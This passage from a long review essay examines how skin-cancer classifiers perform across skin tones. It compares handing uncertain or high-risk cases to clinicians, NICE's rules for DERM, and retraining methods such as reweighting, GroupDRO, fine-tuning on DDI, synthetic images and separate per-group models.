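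In a task that involved judging whether one sentence followed from another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group when the program answered only half the cases. In a task that involved recognising hair colour in celebrity portraits, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the program abstained more.

The X-ray collection is the closest comparison to skin cancer. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed. Letting the network abstain did not consistently improve its results for this group.

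The effect of abstaining on a group's accuracy depends on how confident the program is when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the least confident answers, both right and wrong. The answers that remain are mostly right if the program is right about most of the group's cases, and mostly wrong if it is wrong about most of them. Jones and colleagues proved that, for bell-shaped distributions of confidence, abstaining more often raises a group's accuracy on the remaining cases if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

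Cancers on dark skin are one such group, and the program's accuracy in that group is its sensitivity. On DDI, ModelDerm and DeepDerm each caught far fewer than half of these cancers. If the scores for these cancers roughly follow a bell curve, sending the lesions closest to the threshold to a person would leave the programs with even lower sensitivity on the remaining dark-skin cancers.

To see the effect on patients, suppose each of the three invented groups again has 1,000 lesions, 50 of them malignant. A doctor judges every lesion that scores within 0.5 of the shared threshold of 1.16 and recognises every cancer among them.

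| Group | Lesions sent to the doctor | Cancers missed by program alone | Cancers missed with the doctor's help | Program's sensitivity on the lesions it keeps, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 10 | 5 | 80% / 88% |
| B | 81 | 24 | 15 | 52% / 52% |
| C | 215 | 28 | 18 | 44% / 41% |

The last column shows the pattern that Jones and colleagues describe. But patients also benefit when the doctor finds their cancer, and the number of missed cancers falls in every group. It falls by about half in group A and by little more than a third in groups B and C, so sending cases to a doctor helps most in the group where the program already performed best.

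Group B gets the least help from the doctor, although its only problem is that all its scores are 0.8 too low. Most of its lesions score so far below the threshold that they look like high-confidence benign cases. If the clinic first lowered group B's threshold to 0.36 and moved the handover band with it, group B would get the same results as group A. A low-confidence rule therefore works better after a threshold correction than in place of one. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group once they had trained the model to be about equally accurate in all of them, which also supports retraining.

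### Handing over by category

A category rule sends every lesion of a certain kind to a clinician, whatever score the program gives it. The rule can therefore catch confident mistakes, but only if someone already knows which kinds of lesion the program gets wrong.

DERM, the program that some English hospitals allow to discharge patients, already works under several such rules. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), written partly by employees of DERM's maker, lists the lesions the program must not assess. These include open ulcers, lesions wider than 15 mm, lesions that a doctor has already biopsied, and lesions under a nail or on the palms, soles, genitals or mucosa. The hospital's photographer or healthcare assistant checks the list, and any lesion it excludes goes straight to a dermatologist.

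The evidence supports the rule on body site, since Moleanalyzer pro did badly on nails and many of the cancers that PanDerm missed were on acral skin. The rule should also protect dark-skinned patients, because a larger share of their melanomas grows at these sites. Staff can see where a lesion is, so nobody has to classify the patient's skin tone.

A rule for rare diseases is harder to write, because nobody knows that a lesion is a rare cancer until it is diagnosed. The clinic has to rely on low model confidence, which Rikhye and colleagues found to be more common with rare conditions, or on visible features such as an ulcer.

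NICE requires a healthcare professional to review patients with black or brown skin, which is a category rule based on the patient instead of the lesion. NICE noted that, in the company's recent data, DERM had missed no cancers on skin of types V and VI, but emphasised how few data there were. In the two hospitals Thomas and colleagues studied, 94 lesions on such skin had a final diagnosis. Only two were cancers, one at its earliest stage, and DERM referred both.

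DERM also referred most of the benign lesions on skin types V–VI, clearing only 39 of 88 (44%). The hospitals used two versions of DERM in turn, and if each had cleared these lesions at its overall rate for benign lesions, about 65% would have been cleared. The difference is probably not due to chance. The hospitals' data therefore show an excess of false alarms for these patients, but they include only two cancers, far too few to show whether DERM also misses more.

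A category rule can be used without a program that reads images. Stanford's dermatology clinics introduced one for patients referred by primary care doctors, based on lesion features that dermatologists had chosen in advance as signs of high risk. HealthDay's *Rules based triage system improves patient stratification for skin cancer* (2024) reports the evaluation by Chen and colleagues, who compared 12,302 patients seen after the change with 25,176 seen before it. Patients in the high-risk groups got an appointment 26 days sooner on average. Patients who came through the new lesion pathway were 1.6 times as likely as other patients to have a malignant biopsy result and twice as likely to have melanoma.

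The proportion of patients with a malignant biopsy was about the same before and after the change. The rules therefore brought the right patients forward but did not find more cancers. They also depend on what the referring doctor writes, so if that doctor does not recognise a suspicious lesion on dark skin, the patient will not meet the criteria for a fast appointment.

Skin type can also lower a patient's priority. McNulty (2026) describes a study of people who asked for a routine skin check without a particular worry. Most of the cancers were in patients over 50 with skin types I–III, and the study suggested prioritizing patients by age, skin type and personal history of skin cancer. That makes sense for finding the most cancers per appointment, but it would give a lower priority to dark-skinned patients, whose melanomas doctors already find later.

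### Whether the clinician does better

The DDI preprint by Daneshjou and colleagues gives two different sets of results for the three dermatologists who judged its photographs. In the main text, their sensitivity is 72% on light skin (types I–II) and 59% on dark skin (types V–VI). In the supplementary table, the sensitivity of their majority vote is 84% on light skin (41 of 49 cancers) and 40% on dark skin (19 of 48).

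The table is probably correct. The text gives a p-value of 0.0000088 for the difference, and Fisher's exact test on 41 of 49 and 19 of 48 gives almost exactly the same value. Sensitivities of 72% and 59% on the same cancers would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the smaller gap in the text is unlikely to describe the majority vote.

Even by the table's figures, the dermatologists caught more cancers on dark skin than ModelDerm or DeepDerm. Sending every lesion to these dermatologists would have found more cancers in both groups. However, the gap in sensitivity between the groups would have been 44 percentage points, compared with 29 for ModelDerm and 46 for DeepDerm.

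For common diseases, the dermatologists ranked lesions about equally well on light and dark skin, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81. But their sensitivity was 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin, and their false positive rates were 39% and 21%. This looks like a threshold gap, because the dermatologists called a smaller share of both malignant and benign lesions malignant on dark skin. The pattern is uncertain, since only 16 of the common cancers were on dark skin. If it is real, a clinic might narrow the gap by asking its doctors to use a lower threshold for suspicion on dark skin.

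Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, ran a much larger experiment that included 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. Participants saw photographs from a set of 364 and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. A program then suggested a diagnosis, which they could ignore, add to their list or put first. The photographs showed 46 diseases, mostly rashes and other conditions that look inflamed.

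Without help, 38% of the dermatologists' lists and 19% of the primary care doctors' lists contained the correct diagnosis. Both figures were three or four percentage points lower on dark skin (types V–VI) than on light skin (types I–IV), though the difference for dermatologists could be due to chance. The accuracy of the dermatologists' first choice was five points lower on dark skin, which is firmer evidence of a gap.

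The program was correct 47% of the time and about equally accurate on every skin type. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first choice from 27% to 36%, and of primary care doctors' from 13% to 22%. But the primary care doctors gained less on dark skin, so their accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by five points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that the program prompted primary care doctors to consider diagnoses they did not know how to rule out on dark skin. So even a program that is about equally accurate on every skin type can widen the gap in the final diagnosis, depending on who makes it.

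One of the eight main diseases was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, the family of cancers that includes mycosis fungoides. Dermatologists identified it in 18% of cases without help and 26% with the program's suggestions. On dark skin, their first choice was correct ten percentage points less often, and they were less likely to recommend a biopsy. The lower biopsy rate matters more than the lower accuracy, because a biopsy would have corrected a wrong first impression.

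In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students, including the one by Groh and colleagues. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11, higher in three and not significantly different in two. They rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, and only three of the studies measured errors in real clinics. None took place where most patients have dark skin, so the review can't show whether the lower accuracy is because doctors lack practice with dark skin or because some diseases are harder to see on it.

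How doctors compare with newer programs depends on the doctors' experience. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), Anriot and colleagues found that PanDerm was better at naming the diagnosis than doctors with less than three years' experience, equal to those with three to ten years and slightly worse than those with more than ten.

On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, the doctors' average balanced accuracy was 0.65, against PanDerm's 0.82. LaGrego gives the doctors' specificity as 65%, which implies a sensitivity of about 65%, a little below the 70% implied for PanDerm. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity of all. Passing difficult lesions to an expert therefore probably catches more cancers, but passing them to a junior doctor may gain nothing.

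This comparison is a limited test of escalation because it was not restricted to cases on which the program was unsure. On those cases, the doctor's advantage could be larger, or it could be smaller if the same lesions are hard for everyone. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) also reports that most patients were of European origin and that darker skin was underrepresented.

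All these doctors were judging photographs, and an appointment in person gives them much more information. In DERM-003, a trial that NICE's committee considered, dermatologists examined patients face to face. Their sensitivity was 93.8% and their false positive rate was 23%, compared with 96.0% and 55% for DERM. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, so the main benefit of the examination was fewer false alarms. But the trial included no one with black skin, and for lesions without a biopsy it treated one dermatologist's opinion as the correct answer.

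A dermatologist in the clinic also has an easier task than the participants in Groh and colleagues' experiment, who had to name the disease from photographs. The dermatologist only has to decide whether the lesion is suspicious enough to biopsy, and a pathologist then makes the diagnosis. Low accuracy on photographs therefore exaggerates how many cancers a dermatologist would miss in person. The skin-tone gap could still remain, because the dermatologist decides who gets the biopsy.

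### What reviewing the program's discharges finds

Reading photographs again is cheaper than seeing the patient, and Thomas and colleagues measured what it achieves. At the two hospitals, a dermatologist working with DERM's maker reviewed every patient DERM would have discharged, usually from smartphone photographs and the patient's history. If the reviewer disagreed with the discharge, the case went to a hospital dermatologist.

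With the older version of DERM, the reviewers overturned 583 of 1,561 proposed discharges (37%), and 12 of those patients turned out to have skin cancer. With the newer version, they overturned 734 of 1,783 (41%) and found no cancers. That could mean the newer version is very safe, but a cancer that both DERM and the reviewer missed would come to light only if the patient came back.

The experts who assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Among 1,000 urgent referrals, about 60 of them cancers, review would find roughly two more cancers.

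Such averages are little help in judging the review NICE requires for black and brown skin, because few of the patients had dark skin. Suppose 1% of referred lesions on dark skin are malignant, so that 1,000 referrals include ten cancers. If DERM's sensitivity is 95%, it misses one cancer in every 2,000 referrals, and reviewers will find very few missed cancers. If its sensitivity is 50%, it misses five in every 1,000. The review is therefore most valuable if DERM performs badly on dark skin, and NICE can't yet determine whether it does.

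### Waiting time and specialist capacity

Every lesion a program hands over takes a clinician's time, and dermatologists are scarce. NICE reports that UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. According to a 2021 report that NICE cites, the English health service had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies.

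If a program assessed all 720,000 urgent referrals and passed the least certain 20% to consultants, each of the 659 consultants would have about 220 extra cases a year. The program would also refer the lesions it flagged as suspicious. In practice, DERM can't assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway, so these also go to dermatologists. Each category a hospital excludes reduces the time the program saves.

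Automated discharge shifts some work from the urgent pathway to other services. DERM recognises six types of benign lesion and two types of precancerous lesion, so a patient it discharges may still need a diagnosis and treatment. Clinical experts told NICE that these patients might join the queue for routine appointments. In July 2024 that queue had 441,000 patients, and only 63% of them had waited less than the 18-week target.

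If a group of patients is always sent to a person, their delay depends on which queue they join. Thomas and colleagues' reviewers read the photographs within 48 hours, but an in-person appointment can take far longer. In *Primary Care Skin Lesion Referrals Assessed via Teledermatology*, a British analysis of referrals, patients on the routine pathway waited more than six months on average for professional photographs. Biopsies confirmed a melanoma or other high-risk cancer in 2.7% of those patients.

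DERM's maker told NICE that general practitioners wrongly refer a third of high-risk cancers to this routine pathway, and that Black and Asian patients end up there more often than White patients. The company has an interest in this claim because it supports wider use of its product. If the claim is true, escalation can't help these patients, because their lesions won't reach the program or its reviewer until months later.

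Separate handling by skin colour also requires a record of skin colour. At the Birmingham hospital that Thomas and colleagues studied, the older version of DERM assessed 4,635 lesions with a confirmed outcome, and staff left skin colour blank for 2,904 of them. They recorded it more often after the update, but it was still missing for a third of the lesions. Any patient whose skin colour isn't recorded could miss the extra review.

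Sending patients with dark skin to a person need not put them at a disadvantage, as long as they don't wait longer for a diagnosis, because many other patients want the same service. NICE found that patients generally supported the use of DERM, but many also wanted a face-to-face appointment, and some accepted the program only because a professional would check its answer. Lay members of NICE's committee preferred an examination in person and worried that cancers would be missed if nobody checked DERM's answers.

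## The case for changing the training

A doctor can correct some of a program's mistakes, but that doesn't improve the program itself. On the dark-skin photographs in the DDI dataset, DeepDerm did no better than chance at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones. Researchers who favour retraining argue that such a model never learned what cancer looks like on dark skin, and that nothing a clinic does with its output can make up for that.

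Developers can change the training objective or the data. A new objective makes errors on dark skin count for more during training, but it can only make better use of existing images. New data, real or synthetic, can add examples of cancers that were missing from the original training set.

### Four objectives

For each training image, a loss measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. If the model gives a cancer a risk of p, the usual loss is −log p, so a cancer scored at 50% has a loss of 0.69 and one scored at 5% has a loss of 3.0. For a benign lesion, the loss is −log(1 − p).

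Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all N images:

(1/N) × (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_N)

Standard training minimizes the average error over the training images, which assumes that future patients will resemble those images and that every error matters equally. A group that supplies 5% of the images gets only 5% of the weight in that average, however badly the model does on it.

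Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight, usually 1 divided by the number of images in its group. The training objective becomes the mean of the groups' average losses, so every group counts equally. Developers need a group label for each training image, and the small group's images must be varied enough to learn from. A large network can memorise 30 images of cancers on dark skin. Their loss then falls almost to zero, so a larger weight has little effect.

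GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest average loss among the groups, max(L₁, …, L_G). The algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss, then updates the network. This assumes that a group's loss is high because training has given it too little weight. If a group's lesions are hard to diagnose by any method, the algorithm keeps adding weight with little improvement.

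A hypothetical example shows how these three objectives differ. Suppose 95% of the training images show light skin and 5% show dark skin, and the developers can train any of three models.

| Model | Loss on light skin | Loss on dark skin | Ordinary average | Equal-weight average | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
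| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Ordinary training leads to model 1, reweighting to model 2 and GroupDRO to model 3. Model 3 is slightly better than model 2 for dark-skinned patients but much worse for light-skinned ones.

Adversarial removal of skin-tone information adds a second network, the adversary, which predicts the patient's skin type from the encoder's features. Training improves the adversary's predictions while changing the encoder to make them fail. The encoder's objective is the diagnostic loss plus a multiple of a confusion loss, −(1/6) × (log q₁ + … + log q₆), where q₁ to q₆ are the probabilities the adversary gives to the six skin types. The confusion loss is smallest when all six probabilities are equal, meaning the adversary can't distinguish the skin types.

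The finished program doesn't require a patient's skin type. But the method assumes that skin tone is irrelevant to the diagnosis, which is doubtful. For example, a pigmented band in a nail is more often harmless in people with dark skin.

### Trials on skin images

Daneshjou and colleagues retrained DeepDerm on its original images five times with each of three robust training methods, GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN. CORAL and CDANN push the encoder to produce similar features for every group, CORAL by penalizing differences and CDANN by using an adversary. None narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin on DDI. The ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.61 on skin types I–II and 0.50 on types V–VI. GroupDRO reached 0.63 and 0.50, CDANN 0.61 and 0.48, and CORAL 0.61 and 0.45.

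The team took this as further evidence that the model lacked diverse training images. However, the team had divided the images into ten groups by source and by whether the lesion was malignant, not by skin type. It expected the sources to reflect differences in skin colour. If all five sources contained mostly light skin, GroupDRO had no dark-skin group to prioritise.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) used skin types as groups. They trained on Fitzpatrick17k, about 17,000 clinical photographs from online atlases, sorted into malignant growths, benign growths and other conditions such as rashes. The table gives the AUROC for malignant lesions on light and dark skin, and the average across all 18 combinations of category and skin type.

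| Training method | Average AUROC | Malignant, types I–II | Malignant, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.810 |
| Reweighting | 0.803 | 0.878 | 0.853 |
| GroupDRO | 0.800 | 0.868 | 0.848 |
| GroupDRO, adjusted for group size | 0.780 | 0.852 | 0.877 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.787 | 0.857 | 0.758 |
| Refitting the last layer | 0.790 | 0.863 | 0.813 |
| GroupDRO, adversary and refitting combined | 0.810 | 0.883 | 0.837 |

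Reweighting raised the dark-skin AUROC by 0.043, clearly more than the spread between runs (0.018 for ordinary training and 0.008 for reweighting), and barely lowered performance elsewhere. Plain GroupDRO raised it by a similar amount, but its spread was 0.055, so the gain may be noise. Adjusted GroupDRO, which adds a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups, did best on dark skin but worse than ordinary training on light skin and on average. Adversarial removal on its own widened the gap.

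The positive results probably depend on how many cancers on dark skin the collection contains. *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu, 2026) counts 206 malignant images of types V and VI in Fitzpatrick17k, so reweighting had a fair number of examples to emphasise. But the test images came from the same collection, and *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (Carrión and Norouzi, 2026) puts its label noise above 30%.

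Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a high loss identifies a neglected group. In the ISIC images they used, bandages appeared only on benign lesions, so a network could learn that a bandage means benign. The team digitally added bandages to 100 malignant training images, creating a small group that contradicted this shortcut. A method that emphasises the images an ordinary model got wrong barely helped, because at most 2.75% of the images it picked out belonged to the small group. The rest were hard for other reasons. GroupDRO without the size adjustment also put its extra weight on the wrong groups, those without bandages.

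### Ordinary training as the yardstick

A method can look good on one dataset because its developers tuned it there. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, trained more than 7,000 models to test ten alternatives to ordinary training on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and eye photographs. Two were of skin: HAM10000, which they divided by age and sex, and Fitzpatrick17k, which they divided by skin type.

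The study compared ordinary training with alternatives including resampling, GroupDRO and several ways of removing group information. It ranked the methods on each dataset by overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group and the gap between groups, then tested whether the average ranks differed. No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures, whether the images came from the same source as the training data or from another hospital or scanner.

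The test was strict because it compared every pair of methods and looked for an advantage across very different kinds of image, so its result doesn't contradict the gain that Kumar and colleagues found on Fitzpatrick17k. But a developer has no good reason to expect a method that worked on one image collection to work on another.

SWAD, the method with the best average rank, uses no group labels. It averages the network's weights over many training steps, which tends to make the model perform better on unfamiliar images. It improved performance for all groups, but Zong and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can widen the gap between groups, because those already served well may gain more.

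A simpler change, to how the final model is chosen, had a clearer effect. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues instead discarded every version that another version beat for all groups. From the rest, they kept the one with the highest AUROC in its worst-served group. This significantly improved the worst-served group's results without a significant loss in overall AUROC. The method needs enough labelled cases from each group to compare the versions, but it doesn't change the objective or the training data.

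### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Studies of newer methods report gains on dark skin, but most of the tests include too few dark-skin cancers to confirm them. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025), only 12 of 1,980 HAM10000 images showed type V skin and only four showed type VI. Reweighting by skin type raised accuracy on type VI from 25% to 75% with one network (two more images correct), lowered it from 50% to 25% with another (one fewer) and raised it from 25% to 50% with a third (one more).

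The same group at the University of Hull also tried to avoid skin-type categories. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) measured how far the colour of the skin around each lesion was from a reference colour. They then fitted smooth curves, separately for benign and malignant lesions, to estimate how often the model is right at each distance. An image's weight is one minus that estimate, so it is 0.1 if the model is right on 90% of similar images and 0.4 if it is right on 60%.

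The researchers ran four networks five times each on HAM10000 and on BCN20000, two collections of dermoscopic images. With the new method, most gaps narrowed slightly or stayed about the same, and accuracy held up. Ordinary reweighting by six skin categories was less stable and widened the sensitivity gap for two networks. The new method didn't consistently help MobileNetV2, one of the two small networks.

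The study is more informative about how the choice of skin-tone groups affects the measured gap. Before any correction, the average sensitivity gap was 21 percentage points when the team divided the images into three groups and 29 points when it used six. Smaller groups give more extreme results by chance, so a method can appear to shrink or widen a gap depending on how researchers draw the groups.

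LesionTABE combines adversarial removal with LesionCLIP, an encoder trained on 438,000 pairs of skin images and text. Mexia Diaz and colleagues trained LesionTABE on Fitzpatrick17k and tested it on PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs. Their fairness score is the lowest rate of correct detection in any skin-tone group divided by the highest, so 1 means equality. The score was 0.42 for an ordinary network and 0.56 for LesionTABE, and balanced accuracy rose by about 5% to 71.8%.

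The better encoder alone raised the fairness score to 0.47. The further rise to 0.56 is smaller than the 0.11 spread across five training runs. That spread understates the uncertainty because all five runs were tested on the same patients, who had 1,090 malignant lesions, of which only five were on type V skin and one on type VI. On held-out Fitzpatrick17k images, the score was 0.82, against 0.77 for the ordinary network, a difference well within the noise.

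Njih, Guifo Fodjo and colleagues (2026), in *MIFR*, use a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image of each lesion to classify it as melanoma, mole or basal cell carcinoma. Their training objective combines the diagnostic loss with the adversary's two losses, a term that pulls images of the same disease together, and a term that makes the two images of each lesion produce similar features.

With the new training objective, the accuracy gap between skin types fell from 6.9 to 5.4 percentage points on images from the training sources, while overall accuracy stayed at about 93%. The skin-tone losses alone brought the gap to 5.6 points. On PAD-UFES-20, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.92 and the accuracy gap fell from 20.7 to 14.1 points, but the study's other fairness measure, a ratio, worsened from 0.61 to 0.54. Njih and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs, and the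 PAD-UFES-20 test can include at most the same six dark-skin cancers. The new objective also lowered AUROC from 0.87 to 0.81 on the dermoscopic images of ISIC 2019.

### Fine-tuning on DDI

Changing the data has produced the largest reported improvement on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues continued training all layers of the DeepDerm and HAM10000 models on DDI photographs. They split the 656 photographs at random into 60% for training, 20% for choosing when to stop and 20% for testing, keeping the mix of skin tones and diagnoses the same in each part. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results.

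| Model | Skin types | AUROC before | AUROC after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | I–II | 0.61 | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) |
| DeepDerm | V–VI | 0.50 | 0.74 (0.69–0.80) |
| HAM10000 | I–II | 0.72 | 0.74 (0.72–0.80) |
| HAM10000 | V–VI | 0.57 | 0.77 (0.74–0.80) |

A better ranking can catch the same share of cancers with fewer false alarms, which a lower threshold can't do. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the original HAM10000 model would have to flag 72% of benign lesions on dark skin to catch 80% of the cancers, compared with 42% after fine-tuning. For DeepDerm, the figure falls from 80% to 47%. On dark skin, the fine-tuned models also ranked lesions better than the combined votes of three dermatologists who judged the same photographs (AUROC 0.62).

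Each round trained on about 394 photographs, including only about 29 dark-skin cancers, and tested on about 131, including about ten cancers on types I–II and ten on types V–VI. All 20 rounds drew on the same 48 dark-skin cancers, so the intervals show how much the result depends on the split and understate the uncertainty for new patients. The preprint also doesn't mention keeping each patient's photographs on one side of the split. If a patient appeared on both sides, the test was easier than it should have been.

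The improvement is clearer than its cause. Two-thirds of DDI's dark-skin cancers are uncommon diseases that were rare or absent in the original models' training data, so some of the gain may come from learning those diseases. Some may come from learning the characteristics of Stanford's cameras and clinics, which also supplied the test photographs. A model fine-tuned only on the light-skin photographs would have helped separate these explanations, but the preprint doesn't include one. It also reports only AUROCs for the fine-tuned models, so a clinic would still have to choose a threshold and measure sensitivity.

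Even so, a few hundred suitable images made DeepDerm moderately good at ranking lesions on dark skin, while three new training objectives applied to its old images had not helped.

### Synthetic images

Carrión and Norouzi generated more than 266,000 synthetic images from the same 656 photographs. They first used an image generator to replace the lesions in photographs with healthy skin, and a person checked the results, leaving 309 usable images. They then pasted real lesions onto the healthy skin, a method that works even for a disease with a single photograph, and produced 80,427 images. Finally, they trained a generator on individual diseases and used it to produce 185,400 images, evenly divided among light, medium and dark skin.

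A classifier trained only on real DDI photographs was 82.4% accurate in five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Accuracy was 86.4% after training on synthetic images alone and 90.9% when the classifier was then fine-tuned on real ones. The spread between folds was about 1.5 points or less. A fairness score based on how evenly the classifier detected true cases across skin tones rose from 59% to 87%.

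Accuracy is a weak measure here because a program that called every lesion in DDI benign would be 74% accurate. The classifier trained on real photographs was already more accurate on dark skin (89.7%) than on light skin (83.3%). Training on synthetic images alone raised accuracy on light skin to 88.9% but lowered it on dark skin to 86.0%.

The results on outside images depend on a few cases. Carrión and Norouzi report that synthetic images made from DDI raised accuracy on a checked subset of Fitzpatrick17k from 60.5% to 74.4%. They describe a test set of 55 images, but the percentages fit a set of 43, of which 11 showed dark skin. If the set had 43 images, the gain was six more correct answers, none on dark skin, where the program got eight of 11 images right with or without the synthetic images. Further training on real photographs lowered that to six of 11.

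The team excluded from training any synthetic image made from a test photograph. It doesn't say whether it also trained new disease generators for each fold. If it didn't, a generator that had learned from test photographs could leak information about them into the training data.

Synthetic images also can't show a sign of cancer that is absent from the originals. A melanoma cut from light skin and pasted onto dark skin keeps its original colours, and may not look like a melanoma that grew there. The technique is more promising for varying the background around cancers in the dark-skin images that developers already have.

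A stricter test would control what the training data lack. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* describes experiments that deliberately skewed dermatology training data by sex, skin tone or age to study each shortage separately. The image labels came from clinicians' assessments, so the data are less suitable for studying cancer than a biopsy-confirmed set such as DDI.

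### A separate model for each group

Developers can train a separate model for each skin-tone group. Images of light skin then no longer dominate what the dark-skin model learns, but that model has far fewer images to learn from.

Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, measured the trade-off between having more training images and having images that match the patient's skin tone. They trained models to identify 114 skin conditions in Fitzpatrick17k, counting types I–III as light skin and types IV–VI as dark. A model trained only on dark skin was less accurate on dark skin than one trained only on light skin, because there were many more light-skin images. For light skin, the best training set was types I–IV, which gave 2.1% better accuracy than the full collection.

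Their method, SPARE, therefore trains each group's model on all the images but weights them differently. An image gets a high weight if its diagnosis is a close call, because such images do most to refine the model, and if it resembles the target group. The team measures each property by the smallest change to the image that would alter a network's answer. If the sizes of the two changes average d, the weight is e^(−d).

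| Method | F1, light skin | F1, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 0.449 | 0.490 |
| Separate models, own group's images only | 0.453 | 0.492 |
| SPARE | 0.488 | 0.517 |

Separate models, each trained only on its own group, were almost no better than one shared model. SPARE improved performance for both groups by a useful amount, although the figures are averages of three runs with no spread given. A clinic that uses SPARE has to assign each patient to a group before choosing the model.

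FairMoE, from the same laboratory, builds the specialisation into one network (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*). Each layer has two versions, one mostly for light skin and one mostly for dark skin, and a small routing network chooses between them for each image. Images of intermediate skin tones may pass through a mixture of both. F1 on Fitzpatrick17k rose to 0.486 on light skin and 0.522 on dark skin. On ISIC 2019, with patients divided at age 55, F1 rose from 0.687 to 0.725 for the younger group and from 0.766 to 0.788 for the older one.

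The argument for FairMoE is that skin type helps with diagnosis, so developers should use it instead of removing it. The paper illustrates this with the incorrect claim that melanoma is 20 times as common in African Americans as in other groups. US registries show that it is far rarer in African Americans.

Neither study shows that separate models find more cancers on dark skin. On Fitzpatrick17k, results were already better on dark skin than on light skin, and the 114-condition task mostly tests recognition of rashes and other non-cancerous diseases. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) provides the closest evidence, from experiments on benign and malignant lesions. Performance differed between three skin-type groups even when each supplied the same number of training images. Training a separate model for each group raised AUROC in all three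 and reduced the gap.

### Changing part of the network

Pruning has given mixed results. In the SPARE paper's tables, a pruning method called SCP-FairPrune cut the F1 gap between light and dark skin on Fitzpatrick17k from 0.041 to 0.021. It raised F1 for light skin from 0.449 to 0.469 and left F1 for dark skin at 0.490. In the FairMoE comparison on ISIC 2019, F1 fell slightly for both younger and older patients. Pruning can only remove what a network has learned, so a pruned model is unlikely to recognise a kind of cancer that the original couldn't.

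*Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) describes a version of pruning that needs no skin-tone labels, because it targets the network's reliance on skin features in general. Its developers fine-tuned the networks after pruning them, so any improvement reflects both steps. They also evaluated the method by skin type on ISIC 2019. Njih and colleagues refused to do this because dermoscopic images show too little of the surrounding skin to judge its tone.

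Whether refitting the last layer works depends on which features the encoder has already learned, as two experiments by Kumar and colleagues show. In the bandage experiment, refitting on a balanced set of images raised accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages from 56% to 87%. The encoder had evidently learned the features for recognising cancer, but the old last layer had relied on the bandage instead. On Fitzpatrick17k, refitting barely changed the AUROC for dark-skin cancers, from 0.810 to 0.813, so the last layer was apparently not the main obstacle.

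Another possibility is to add a correction to each patient's result. A group threshold is equivalent to adding the same offset to every score in the group, which doesn't change their order. *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (2026) proposes offsets that depend on the patient. In the simplest form, the offset is added to the score, which can change the ranking within a skin-tone group. For example, if a 30-year-old's mole scores 0.6 and a 75-year-old's melanoma scores 0.5, an offset of 0.2 for older patients ranks the melanoma higher. But an offset on the score can use only what the clinic knows about the patient, and can't reveal a visual sign that the encoder missed.

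### Google's sequence of remedies

Rikhye and colleagues came closest to directly comparing post-hoc fixes with retraining. Their model had been less accurate at Stanford's clinics than on its developers' data, largely because the clinics saw a different mix of diseases. They set aside about a fifth of the Stanford cases for adapting the model and tested every remedy on the rest, 1,340 cases with photographs taken by clinicians and 400 with photographs taken by patients. The table gives the model's top-three accuracy.

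| Remedy | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibration only | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Full retraining on the old images, resampled to Stanford's mix of diseases, with recalibration | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Full retraining with randomly chosen Stanford cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Full retraining with mostly unfamiliar Stanford cases added | 83.7% | 80.2% |
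| The same, with recalibration | 85.3% | 83.1% |
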